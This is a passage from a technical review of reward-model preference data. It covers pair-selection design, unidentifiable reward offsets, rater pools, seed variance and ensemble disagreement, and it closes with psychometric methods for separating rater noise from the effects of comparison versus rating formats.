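A link based on few comparisons is even less precise when the match is uneven. If C beats B 95% of the time, 10 labels leave a variance of about 2.1 in the estimated score gap, compared with 0.4 for an even match. There is also a 60% chance that C wins all 10 comparisons, in which case the loss keeps falling no matter how far apart the scores move.

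Ratings don't need such links, because the estimated difference between A and D depends only on their ratings, provided the raters use the scale the same way for both.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the choice of pairs affects the accuracy of the scores. They describe the graph by its Laplacian, a matrix that records what share of the comparisons falls on each pair. The matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is zero if the graph is in separate pieces, and close to zero if only a few comparisons hold it together. For d answers and n comparisons, each with noise of size σ, the expected squared error, added up over all the answers, is at most

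constant × σ² d / (λ₂ n)

The constant depends partly on how far apart the true scores can be. The worst-case error can't fall below the order of σ² d²/n, whichever pairs the developer chooses. Some simple designs reach that limit, while others have a much larger worst-case error.

| Pairs compared | How the worst-case error grows |
|---|---|
| Every answer with every other | d²/n |
| Every answer with one central answer | d²/n |
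| Every answer with a few others, well mixed | d²/n |
| Each answer with the next in a line | Between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| All pairs within two clusters, plus one pair joining them | Between d³/n and d⁴/n |

If the number of answers doubles, the first three designs need about four times as many comparisons to keep the same total error, and the last two need at least eight times as many. With 100 answers in two clusters of 50, only one of the 2,451 compared pairs joins the clusters, so that pair gets very few labels if the developer spreads labels evenly across pairs.

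Comparing every other answer with one central answer does surprisingly well, since for 100 answers it needs 99 pairs instead of 4,950. But the bounds ignore constant factors, and the design works poorly if the central answer is much worse than the rest, because almost every comparison would then have the same result and provide little information. The well-mixed design doesn't depend on a single answer, and Shah and colleagues prefer it to comparing every pair when the budget is small.

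Shah and colleagues also analyzed comparisons that report how much better one answer is as a number, and the error still depends on which pairs are compared.

These results treat each answer as a separate item with its own score. A reward model uses the text, so it can apply what it learns from one answer to others that share features such as length or accuracy, even if no one has compared them. But the data may not separate the effects of those features. If the more accurate answer in every pair is also the longer one, a reward model that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length will fit the labels equally well. The two models will give different scores to a long answer with a mistake in it, and more pairs of the same kind won't show which model to prefer.

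### A separate constant for each prompt

Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt is a separate piece of the comparison graph. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the consequence as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where r is the score of answer y to prompt x, and C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Both sets of scores have exactly the same Bradley-Terry loss. No number of comparisons within prompts can determine C(x), because it cancels out of every one of them.

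This is often harmless, because when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt, the constant shifts all their scores equally. The constant matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping only examples that score above 2 for further training.

The constant also matters when a developer combines several reward models. Suppose three models score two answers to a prompt 7 and 6, 4 and 3.5, and 1 and 1.5. Two of the three score the first answer higher. A cautious developer who takes the lowest score for each answer gets 1 and 1.5, and picks the second. Both of those scores come from the third model because its constant is low, so the other two models have no influence. Averaging avoids this because the constants add the same amount to both answers' scores.

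Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the problem by adding a small penalty to the loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to zero. *RewardUQ*, a 2026 comparison of methods for measuring reward-model uncertainty, includes its own version of this penalty. The penalty makes the scores of different reward models easier to combine, but it sets their level by convention, so a prompt with two excellent answers and a prompt with two terrible ones both end up with scores centered on zero.

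Ratings can supply the missing information. If raters give two answers to one prompt a 6 and a 7, and two answers to another prompt a 1 and a 2, a reward model trained on the ratings has to score the first pair higher. This works only if raters apply the same standard to both prompts, so lenient and strict raters should each judge a mix of prompts.

Measurements suggest that these offsets can be large. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and used them to score RewardBench answers on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the average variance across the ten models, first for the preferred answer's score and then for the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores.

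| Type of question | Variance of one score | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the models' deviations on the two answers were unrelated, and rejected answers varied as much as preferred ones, the gap would have a variance of about 8 to 11. The actual variances are much lower, so most of the variation in single scores is common to both answers and cancels out in the gap. Each model could be adding one constant to all its scores or a different constant for each prompt, and the table doesn't show which. Either way, these offsets make the raw scores of two reward models harder to compare, in addition to the difference in scales.

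A small variance in the gap doesn't guarantee that the models all score the same answer higher, though. If all ten give two answers almost the same score, the gaps will all be close to zero but may have opposite signs.

### Rewards that unlimited data can't determine

The prompt constant is an example of partial identifiability, which means that even unlimited data would leave several possibilities open. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible given each of several kinds of data. The paper studies agents that act in steps, but much of the theory carries over to a language model that writes an answer word by word.

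Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If raters always pick the better answer, even unlimited comparisons reveal only the order of the answers, because a reward gap of 0.1 produces the same labels as a gap of 10. If raters make mistakes at Bradley-Terry rates, the better answer wins 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and nearly 100% of the time when it is 10, so the win rates reveal the sizes of the gaps.

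This advantage depends on the strong assumptions that raters judge each pair many times, their mistakes follow the formula exactly, and the learner knows their reliability β. If β is unknown, the raters' choices don't determine the scale of the scores, as in the earlier example where careless raters and a large gap produced the same choices as careful raters and a small one.

Whether an open question matters depends on what the developer does with the scores. Skalse and colleagues count it as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Choosing the best of several answers requires only their order. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model also depends on the gaps between scores, so two reward models that agree on every winner can train noticeably different systems. In the ideal case, that training multiplies the odds of writing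 one answer rather than another by exp(gap / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 3 by 20.

Comparisons of whole answers also can't determine which part of an answer earned the reward. A reward model could give a point as soon as the correct name appears, or at the end of any answer that contains it. Both models rank finished answers the same way, but they can score unfinished answers differently, which matters to a developer who wants to use the model to judge unfinished answers.

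Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data narrows the set of possible rewards if each kind rules out some that the other allows. This gives little support for collecting both ratings and comparisons, because perfectly accurate ratings would make comparisons redundant. The practical reason to collect both is that real ratings are rounded and noisy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover small datasets or raters who depart from the assumed formula.

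### Single labels, discarded labels and small rater pools

The rest of the missing data concerns who judged the answers and which judgments the developer kept. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare their Community Alignment dataset with PRISM and with HH, Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
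|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons by the median rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

If the aim is to learn what people prefer on average, collecting one label on each of many pairs is usually a better use of a fixed budget than collecting repeated labels on a few. But a single label can't show whether a pair would split raters 55 to 45 or 95 to 5. Even 10 labels give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the true split is 60 to 40.

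When several raters label the same comparison, developers often keep only the majority choice, which makes a 6 to 4 vote look the same as a 10 to 0 vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead trains on the vote split and uses a model trained on majority labels as one baseline.

Some developers go further and remove disputed pairs. Suppose five raters judge each pair, 70% of people prefer the first answer, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. All five raters will pick the first answer 16.8% of the time and the second 0.24% of the time, so 98.6% of the remaining verdicts favor the first. The Bradley-Terry gap should be 0.85, but the remaining labels imply a gap of 4.2, exactly five times as large. A reward model trained on these cleaner-looking data will be overconfident.

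Discarding ties creates a different gap, because no label then pulls the scores of equally good answers together. This may contribute to a weakness described in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), which is that reward models that separate good answers from bad can still be poor at recognizing when two answers are equally good. The best reward models agree with the annotated preferences on 94% of RewardBench and 84% of its successor, RewardBench 2. But when a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, reinforcement learning favors one of them for no good reason. Two reward models can also disagree about which one to favor, and the data contain no label showing that the answers were tied.

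More labels from the same people can't make up for a small pool of raters. The 115 raters for HH averaged almost 1,500 comparisons each. Even if they were a random sample and contributed equally, an estimate of the share of people with some lasting taste would have a standard error of up to 4.7 percentage points, however many comparisons each person made. With 3,603 raters, it would be up to 0.8 points. Neither figure includes the error from recruiting an unrepresentative group, which could easily be larger. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues also provide a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

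### Answers too alike to reveal a preference

Even a large and varied group of raters can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the labels won't show this difference.

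To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four replies. Three were written and selected to reflect different values, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. The analysis used two dimensions from research on world values, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression.

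People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expressive values. Nearly all of the 21 language models, answering in English, fell on the secular and self-expressive side. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one reflected survival values 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably help.

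Rater noise probably accounts for some of the variation between people. Each person's position on a dimension was an average of roughly seven choices, or fewer after the researchers excluded choices of the ordinary reply. If everyone had picked at random among the other three replies, those averages would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey included no repeated questions, which could have helped separate this noise from lasting differences in values.

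The researchers' second experiment avoided this problem by using an AI judge with a fixed goal. GPT-4o labeled pairs of replies to PRISM prompts by choosing whichever better reflected a given value, such as tradition. The researchers kept the prompts and labeling rule the same and changed only the candidate replies. They then adapted language models to the labels using four methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning.

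The adapted models hardly moved toward the chosen value when they were trained on labels for ordinary replies from one model or for PRISM's original replies from 21 models. With training methods such as DPO, they beat the original model about as often as chance would predict. The researchers then asked a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" at once. The adapted models won about 70% to 90% of the time when trained on labels for these replies.

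Since the labeling rule never changed, the improvement must come from the candidate replies. Four varied replies from one model were more useful than independent replies from 21 models. The result doesn't show that real raters' labels would improve as much, because the same judge labeled the data and scored the results. That judge matched human labels on only 86% of test pairs for one dimension and 78% for the other. Real raters may also choose a reply for its clarity or length instead of its values.

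For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used this method to write three of the four replies that opened each conversation. The same approach might help with other gaps. For example, a developer who wants to know how raters value a reminder to check recent sources needs pairs in which only one answer has the reminder.

### What the starting model contributes

When preference data don't settle which answer is better, a reward model's scores can depend on the language model it was trained from. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

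Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models get value biases from the language models they are built on. Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama tended to favor words about achievement and freedom, while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships. The original language models showed the same difference before preference training. When the researchers trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, the difference appeared again and was hard to remove with more data.

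One-word answers to questions about values are unlike most preference data, so the starting model probably matters most for them and may matter less for ordinary answers. Still, a study that trains one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons needs to start both from the same language model, or it may mistake a difference inherited from the starting models for an effect of the format. *RewardUQ* also found that the starting model's size and earlier training had the largest effect on the quality of the scores and uncertainty estimates.

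### Training randomness

Even with the same starting model and the same labels, the random seed can change the result. Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They trained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch with different seeds. They then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and model size. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and choosing helpful replies in a conversation.

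The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out labels, but they often ranked different answers first when given many new ones. At the largest size, their accuracy was 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The table shows how often two of the largest models ranked the same summary first.

| Summaries to choose from | Same original T5 | Different original T5 |
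|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% |

The column for the same T5 shows training randomness as defined here. The other column adds the effect of different text samples, because the first seed also determined which sample each T5 learned from.

When models choose different summaries from a set of 16, their choices may be almost equally good. When one model picked the best of 16 summaries, it scored its choice 1.78 points above a typical summary on average. Models built on the same T5 scored those choices 1.58 points above a typical summary, or about 89% of that improvement, and models built on a different T5 scored them 1.35 points above, or about 76%. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

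*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) also found nearly equal accuracy across seeds, with three Bradley-Terry reward models reaching 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6%. The average size of the gap between two answers' scores varied more, by up to 8%. These accuracies would still allow any two of the models to disagree on up to about half of the pairs.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) attribute differences between reward models to too little preference data, randomness in training and, where people give scores directly, differences of opinion. Differences of opinion can't explain why their ten models disagree, since all ten learned from the same labels. The other two causes work together, because scarce data leaves several sets of scores that fit, and the random seed affects which of them training reaches.

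### Disagreement between models as a warning sign

If seeds matter most where data are scarce, developers could use disagreement between reward models to decide where to collect more. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested a related idea with five models that each predict which of two answers is better. Their average prediction was right for 92.0% of pairs in the tenth where they agreed most closely, but only 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most.

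Disagreement between the models predicts their errors, but imprecisely. Given one pair that the models got wrong and one that they got right, they disagreed more on the pair they got wrong 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Disagreement can also arise because two answers are so close that small differences between the models change the winner, even if many raters have judged similar pairs. In that case, more labels would do little good.

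Developers can also use the disagreement during training. Banerjee and colleagues gave less weight to scores on which their reward models disagreed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B many times and judged the results with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the chance that training made the model worse ranged from 28% to 64%, depending on how far it could move the model from the original. With the weighting, the chance was 5% to 7%.

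Neither approach helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging five models built on different versions of T5 gave better results than using one, but did not prevent these shared errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, so raters showed no obvious preference for them. After reinforcement learning, about half the replies were lists when the reward came from any one of three of the models, or from the average of all five. To find out whether people want that many lists, a developer would have to show raters some of the new replies alongside versions written as paragraphs.

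## Study designs that tell rater noise from format effects

The minimum design for separating rater noise from a format effect has the same raters judge the same pairs of answers four times, twice by comparing the two answers and twice by rating each one. The judgments should come in random order and far enough apart that raters don't repeat what they remember. The repeats supply the noise baseline that the study by Bansal and colleagues lacked.

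### Separating true reversals from noise

Suppose ties are impossible and each rater has a true preference about every pair, meaning the one they would report in a given format without noise. When comparing two answers, a rater picks against this preference with probability p. When rating them, the rater gives the higher rating to the wrong one with probability q. If the errors are independent, the earlier reasoning about agreement and error rates gives

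repeat disagreement when comparing = 2p(1 − p)

repeat disagreement when rating = 2q(1 − q)

Now take a pair on which the rater's true preference is the same in both formats. A comparison and a set of ratings will disagree if exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability

d = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

This is the disagreement that noise alone would produce. If the format reverses the true preference, the two judgments disagree when both are correct or both are errors, which has a probability of 1 − d. Let t be the share of pairs with a true reversal. The observed disagreement between formats, D, is then

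D = (1 − t)d + t(1 − d)

and solving for t gives

t = (D − d) / (1 − 2d)

For example, suppose raters contradict themselves on 18% of pairs when comparing and on 32% when rating. Then p is 0.1, q is 0.2, and d is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If comparisons and ratings disagree on 34% of pairs, t is 0.08 / 0.48, or about 17%.

The share of true reversals is twice the eight-point gap between 34% and 26% because noise also hides reversals. On about a quarter of the pairs with a true reversal, an error makes the two formats appear to agree. Of the 34 points of disagreement, about 12 come from true reversals and 22 from noise.

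The baseline d equals the average of the two repeat-disagreement rates plus (p − q)², which is usually tiny. Here the average is 25% and d is 26%. A researcher can therefore get a good first impression by checking whether answers differ more often between formats than they do, on average, when the same format is repeated.

With 500 pairs, and using all four ways to match a comparison with a set of ratings, the 17% estimate has a standard error of about three percentage points. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about seven points, so an estimate of 17% would be barely distinguishable from zero.

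### When the assumptions fail

Raters who remember their earlier answers look more consistent than they are. If memory halved the repeat disagreement in the example, to 9% and 16%, and left the disagreement between formats at 34%, the formula would give 29% true reversals instead of 17%. Asking unrelated questions between repeats makes the earlier answers harder to remember. A researcher can also check for this effect by repeating some pairs after an hour and others after a week.

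Long gaps create the opposite problem, because raters' opinions may drift. If the two comparisons are a month apart but each is only a day from a set of ratings, the disagreement between repeats includes changes of opinion that are mostly absent from the disagreement between formats. The estimate of true reversals will then be too low, and may be negative. Two comparison sessions and two rating sessions can be ordered in six ways. Using all six equally often makes the average gap between judgments in the same format equal to the average gap between judgments in different formats.

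The formula also assumes that every pair has the same error rates, although close pairs are surely noisier than clear ones. This can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with no errors or reversals. On the other half, raters err 30% of the time in both formats, and 40% of these pairs have a true reversal. The true reversal rate over all pairs is 20%, but the formula gives about 6%. Now suppose there are no true reversals, but raters err 30% of the time on one half of the pairs when comparing and 30% of the time on the other half when rating, and make no other errors. The formula then gives a reversal rate of 16%. Grouping the pairs by closeness and applying the formula to each group reduces both biases, as does collecting more repeats.

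The formula does not account for ties. This matters little for gambles, and Braga leaves ties out in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* because people usually give two bets equal values less than 5% of the time. But in the human ratings collected by Bansal and colleagues, 41% of pairs tied. A researcher who drops ties should drop every pair that tied in any of the four judgments, so that all the rates describe the same pairs, but this removes the close pairs on which a format effect is most likely. Forcing raters to choose turns ties into noise. Keeping the ties and comparing the full tables is probably better. These tables show how often two judgments name the same winner, name opposite winners, or include a tie, within each format and between formats.

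### True-and-error models

Decision researchers have developed this approach in most detail for choices between gambles. In a true-and-error model, each person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions, and every answer has some chance of being an error. *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) traces the approach to an error model that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. In the usual design, people answer each question twice per block, with other questions in between.

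Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives the equations for a choice between a safe gamble and a risky one. If a share a of people truly prefer the safe gamble and the error rate is e, the probability of choosing it both times is

a(1 − e)² + (1 − a)e²

and the probability of giving two different answers is 2e(1 − e). The two answers can combine in four ways, which leaves three free proportions to explain with two unknowns. The model can therefore fail, which makes it testable.

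The table shows one of ten such choices from a study of 327 people. The middle column comes from the data, and the other columns show each model's predictions.

| Two answers | People | If the two choices were independent | If only the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, risky | 75 | 37 | 75 |
| Risky, safe | 31 | 69 | 35.5 |
| Safe, risky | 40 | 78 | 35.5 |
| Safe, safe | 181 | 143 | 181 |

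In the fitted true-and-error model, 72% of people prefer the safe gamble and the error rate is 12%. The model passed the statistical test on all ten choices, while the assumption that choices are independent failed on all ten. This is expected, because people have different tastes and their earlier answers help predict their later ones.

Error rates also differ between people. Birnbaum separated the 183 participants who contradicted themselves on at most one of the ten choices from the other 144. Estimated error rates were 0% to 4% in the consistent group and 9% to 32% in the rest. Sorting people by consistency guarantees some gap, but one this large suggests that a single error rate doesn't describe all raters well.

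Repeating each question is especially useful for judging individuals. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models*, discuss two choices that should match according to several theories. Of 124 students who answered each question once, 45 switched between the safe and the risky gamble. Some of the 45 may have had preferences that contradict those theories, and others may have slipped on one question, but one answer to each question isn't enough to tell them apart.

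Birnbaum and Bahra's experiments show that an apparent mistake can remain after correcting for noise. One gamble offers a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12. Another offers an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. The first is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, yet over half of the students in an earlier study chose the second. After correcting for random error, Birnbaum and Bahra found that most individuals still systematically chose the worse gamble in problems of this kind. Their model counts a choice as an error only if it departs from what the person usually prefers, so a rater who consistently made the same kind of mistake in judging AI answers would have a low error rate.

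Schramm points out that true-and-error models, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, contain no scores. If people choose each of two answers about half the time, the Bradley-Terry model estimates that the answers are close in quality. A true-and-error model can distinguish raters whose preferences changed between blocks from raters who made many errors within a block. This takes a lot of data, often from several sessions of an hour or more. In Schramm's simulations, a method that pooled information across people reduced the squared error of the estimates by a third to just over half.

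### Are repeated choices independent?

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober model repeated choices by assuming that a person has a collection of rankings and draws one at random each time. If a person picks the same option 14 times out of 20, all 20 answers may reflect real, varying preferences, so the other six aren't necessarily errors. The researchers' statistical test also assumes that the draws are independent and the probabilities of the rankings stay the same.

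Birnbaum objects that this test uses only the proportion of times each option wins, and those proportions can be the same for very different people. Suppose two people each answer three questions (A or B, B or C, and A or C) 100 times. The first person's answers follow the order A, B, C about a third of the time, C, A, B a third of the time, and B, C, A a third of the time. The second person's answers always form a circle. Two-thirds of the time they pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, and one-third of the time they make the opposite choices. Both people therefore pick A over B, B over C, and C over A about two-thirds of the time. A table of win rates for AI answers has the same limitation, so researchers should keep each rater's full pattern of answers.

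Birnbaum also reanalyzed data from 18 people who had made each choice 20 times. For 15 of them, answers given close together agreed more than answers given far apart, as they would if preferences drifted. The median correlation between distance and agreement was −0.58.

Regenwetter's group disputed this in *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013). They applied an existing test that counts how often a person's answer changes from one presentation of a question to the next. Only about 3% of 540 tests rejected independence with constant probabilities, roughly what chance alone would produce. Their simulations also showed that two tests Birnbaum had introduced in 2012 had unknown false-alarm rates, which depended on the underlying choice probabilities and how the researcher coded the data. Birnbaum had used only a third of the data, and the results did not replicate within the same people on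 the rest.

The 540 tests are weaker evidence against drift than they look. Someone who picks a gamble 80% of the time in the first ten presentations and 20% in the last ten would change their answer about 6.4 times on average, compared with about 9.5 times for someone with a constant 50% chance of picking it. The standard error is about 2.2, so a single test would usually miss even this large a shift.

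Whether a minority answer is a slip or a brief change of mind matters little for the minimum design, because the formula for d is the same in both cases. Drift matters much more. If preferences are stable within a session but change between sessions, repeats an hour apart will miss variation that affects comparisons and ratings made weeks apart, and that missed variation will look like a format effect.

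### Random error and the classic reversals

The studies of bets offer a good test of how far noise can explain reversals. People often choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, while few do the opposite. Researchers have usually treated this lopsided pattern as proof that the reversals are systematic, but noise can also be lopsided. If a share a of raters truly prefer answer A, and nobody has a true reversal, then

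(A wins when comparing, B when rating) − (B wins when comparing, A when rating) = (2a − 1)(q − p)

where each bracket on the left stands for the share of judgments with that pattern. With 90% of raters preferring A and error rates of 10% for comparisons and 30% for ratings, 25% of judgments show the first pattern and 9% the second. The noisier format simply loses more of A's large lead.

Braga tested whether errors of this kind could explain the original results. The 1971 error model has one error rate for choices and another for the order of prices, and the formula for d above gives its predicted reversal rate. Lichtenstein and Slovic had rejected the model after assuming that half the people truly preferred each bet. Braga instead looked for the values that fit best. In the largest sample, with 1,038 sets of answers, the best fit had 12% of people preferring the safe bet, a 46% error rate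 for choices, which is almost random, and no errors in prices. Even with these implausible values, the model failed the statistical test, as it did in the other two samples.

More flexible models of noise explain preference reversals better. Braga shows that random variation in each person's preferences can reproduce many datasets exactly if the tendencies behind choices and prices vary between people and are correlated. However, the necessary mix of preferences is hard to justify, and it can't explain why some experiments with repetition and feedback found about equal numbers of reversals in both directions. Blavatskyy's *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice* also shows that a simple model of random choice can generate systematic reversals. A lopsided pattern of reversals therefore isn't enough to rule out noise, though these models don't show that noise causes the pattern in practice.

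Experiments with repeated questions provide better evidence. In Schmidt and Hey's *Are Preference Reversals Errors?* (2004), participants worked through the problems on five occasions, three of which involved choices. Schmidt and Hey concluded that pricing errors could account for a considerable fraction of reversals, while choice errors played only a minor part.

In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) valued bets without asking people for a price. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between a bet and sums of cash from £4 to £12. The long shot offered a 30% chance of £40, and the safer bet offered a 70% chance of £15. Each choice appeared four times, mixed in with many others. A bet's value was the sum at which a person would choose the bet about half the time.

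In direct choices between the bets, people picked the safe one 83% of the time. The safe bet's median value, inferred from choices between it and cash, was a little over £9, compared with £7 for the long shot. Only ten of the 101 people had values that contradicted their usual choice between the two bets, and another ten had a tie in either their values or their choices. When Loomes and Pogrebna asked the same people to state values directly, the usual reversals were common again. People stated higher values for all the bets than their choices implied.

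This is strong evidence against noise as the main explanation, because people's repeated choices formed a mostly consistent order and their stated values were also quite regular, but the two didn't match. The result also fits the conclusion of Tversky and colleagues, described earlier, that most reversals come from pricing rather than from circular choices.

A similar experiment would work for AI answers. Researchers could write a series of reference answers from poor to excellent, and have raters compare each new answer with all of them several times. The point where a new answer wins half its comparisons would be its place on the scale, so nobody would have to rate it. If the same rater's direct ratings repeatedly put two answers in a different order, noise would be an unlikely cause. The experiment would take a lot of rater time, though. Loomes and Pogrebna estimated that an ideal version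 of their design could take four or five hundred choices for one pair of bets, and AI answers take longer to read than bets.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

With scores instead of winners, researchers can use a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Noise makes the correlation between two measurements smaller than the correlation between the things they measure. The correction is

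corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the correlation between two measurements in the same format. Suppose a rater's ratings of many answers have a correlation of 0.60 with the same rater's ratings a week later. Scores worked out from the rater's comparisons have a correlation of 0.80 with a second set, and the two formats have a correlation of 0.55 with each other. The corrected correlation is

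0.55 / √(0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.79

If the formats measured exactly the same thing, the observed correlation would have been about 0.69, so noise explains most, but not all, of the gap between 0.55 and 1.

The formula for true reversals is the same correction in another form. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the repeat disagreement in the two formats, it becomes

1 − 2t = (1 − 2D) / √((1 − 2R₁)(1 − 2R₂))

In the earlier example this is 0.32 / √(0.64 × 0.36), or about 0.67, which again makes t about 17%.

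The correction depends on the type of reliability used. Agreement between different raters understates reliability here because it counts lasting differences of taste as noise, and the correction would then hide a real format effect. The reliability of an average over 25 raters is too high to use for one rater's ratings. Correlations also ignore the general level of the scores, so a format that raises every rating by a point leaves the correlation unchanged. In small samples, the corrected correlation can exceed 1 because the estimates are imprecise.

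### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A single correlation between formats also can't show whether a format changes one quality or affects several in the same way. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design to test this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and examine all the correlations together. The table gives an invented example with two qualities of AI answers and two formats. Its diagonal shows how strongly each measurement correlates with a repeat of itself.

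| | Accuracy, rated | Tone, rated | Accuracy, compared | Tone, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rated | 0.80 | | | |
| Tone, rated | 0.40 | 0.80 | | |
| Accuracy, compared | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| Tone, compared | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Accuracy ratings correlate at 0.50 across the two formats, while accuracy in one format and tone in the other correlate at only 0.10, so both formats measure accuracy. But accuracy and tone ratings within the same format correlate at 0.40. The extra 0.30 must come from something that affects both ratings within a format, such as a rater's general impression of the answer.

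If a measurement is the sum of a trait, a method effect and noise, these figures divide its variance into 50% trait, 30% method and 20% error. This division assumes that the two methods' effects are unrelated and equally strong. Here the trait and method shares add up to the repeat correlation of 0.80, which leaves no other stable variance. If the correlation for accuracy across formats were only 0.40, another 10% of the variance would be stable but specific to accuracy in one format. This might happen if raters notice missing facts only when comparing responses.

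In *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance* (1987), Cote and Buckley pooled the results of 70 published studies. On average, about 42% of the variance came from the trait, 26% from the method and 32% from error. For measures of attitudes, the method's share was about 41%. If judgments of AI answers were similar, format could matter nearly as much as noise. But "method" in these studies covers much more than the form of the question. Many of them compare people's ratings of themselves with other people's ratings of them, so part of the method's share reflects differences between the people answering. The averages are a reason to measure the effect of format on judgments of AI answers, but they don't show how large it is.

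### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends this idea to any number of influences at once. A facet, in this theory, is any condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the rater or the format. In a crossed design, every rater judges every answer in every format. Researchers can then estimate how much of the variance comes from each facet and each combination of facets.

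| Source of variance | Meaning for scores of AI answers |
|---|---|
| Answer | Some answers are better by general agreement |
| Rater | Some raters are more lenient |
| Format | One format produces higher scores |
| Answer and rater together | Raters have lasting differences of taste |
| Answer and format together | A format favors some answers, for all raters |
| Answer, rater and format together | A format changes one rater's view of some answers |
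| Repeats of the same judgment | Rater noise |

Only repeated judgments can separate the last two rows. To put comparisons on the same scale as ratings, a study also needs to convert them, for example by scoring each answer by the share of a fixed set of other answers that it beats.

Researchers can use the results to plan a larger study. Suppose the variance is 1 for answers, 0.5 for answers and raters together, 0.2 for answers and formats together, and 1 for noise, and that nothing else affects the order of the answers. If n raters each judge every answer once in a single format, the reliability of the average scores, as a measure of quality across formats, is

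1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.5/n + 1/n)

With one format, reliability is 0.37 for one rater and 0.74 for ten. It cannot exceed 0.83, because adding raters doesn't reduce the format variance of 0.2. Ten raters who each use two formats once also reach 0.83, the same as an unlimited number of raters using one format. This calculation treats the formats as a sample of those the developer might have used. A developer who cares only about ratings has no reason to average over formats.

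### Three annotators and eight models

This method overturned the researchers' own results in *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026). Sadab and Sakhawat had eight language models summarize the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then scored, on a five-point scale, how well the emojis captured the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences. Each speaker rated every model's emojis for every sentence, giving 6,960 ratings.

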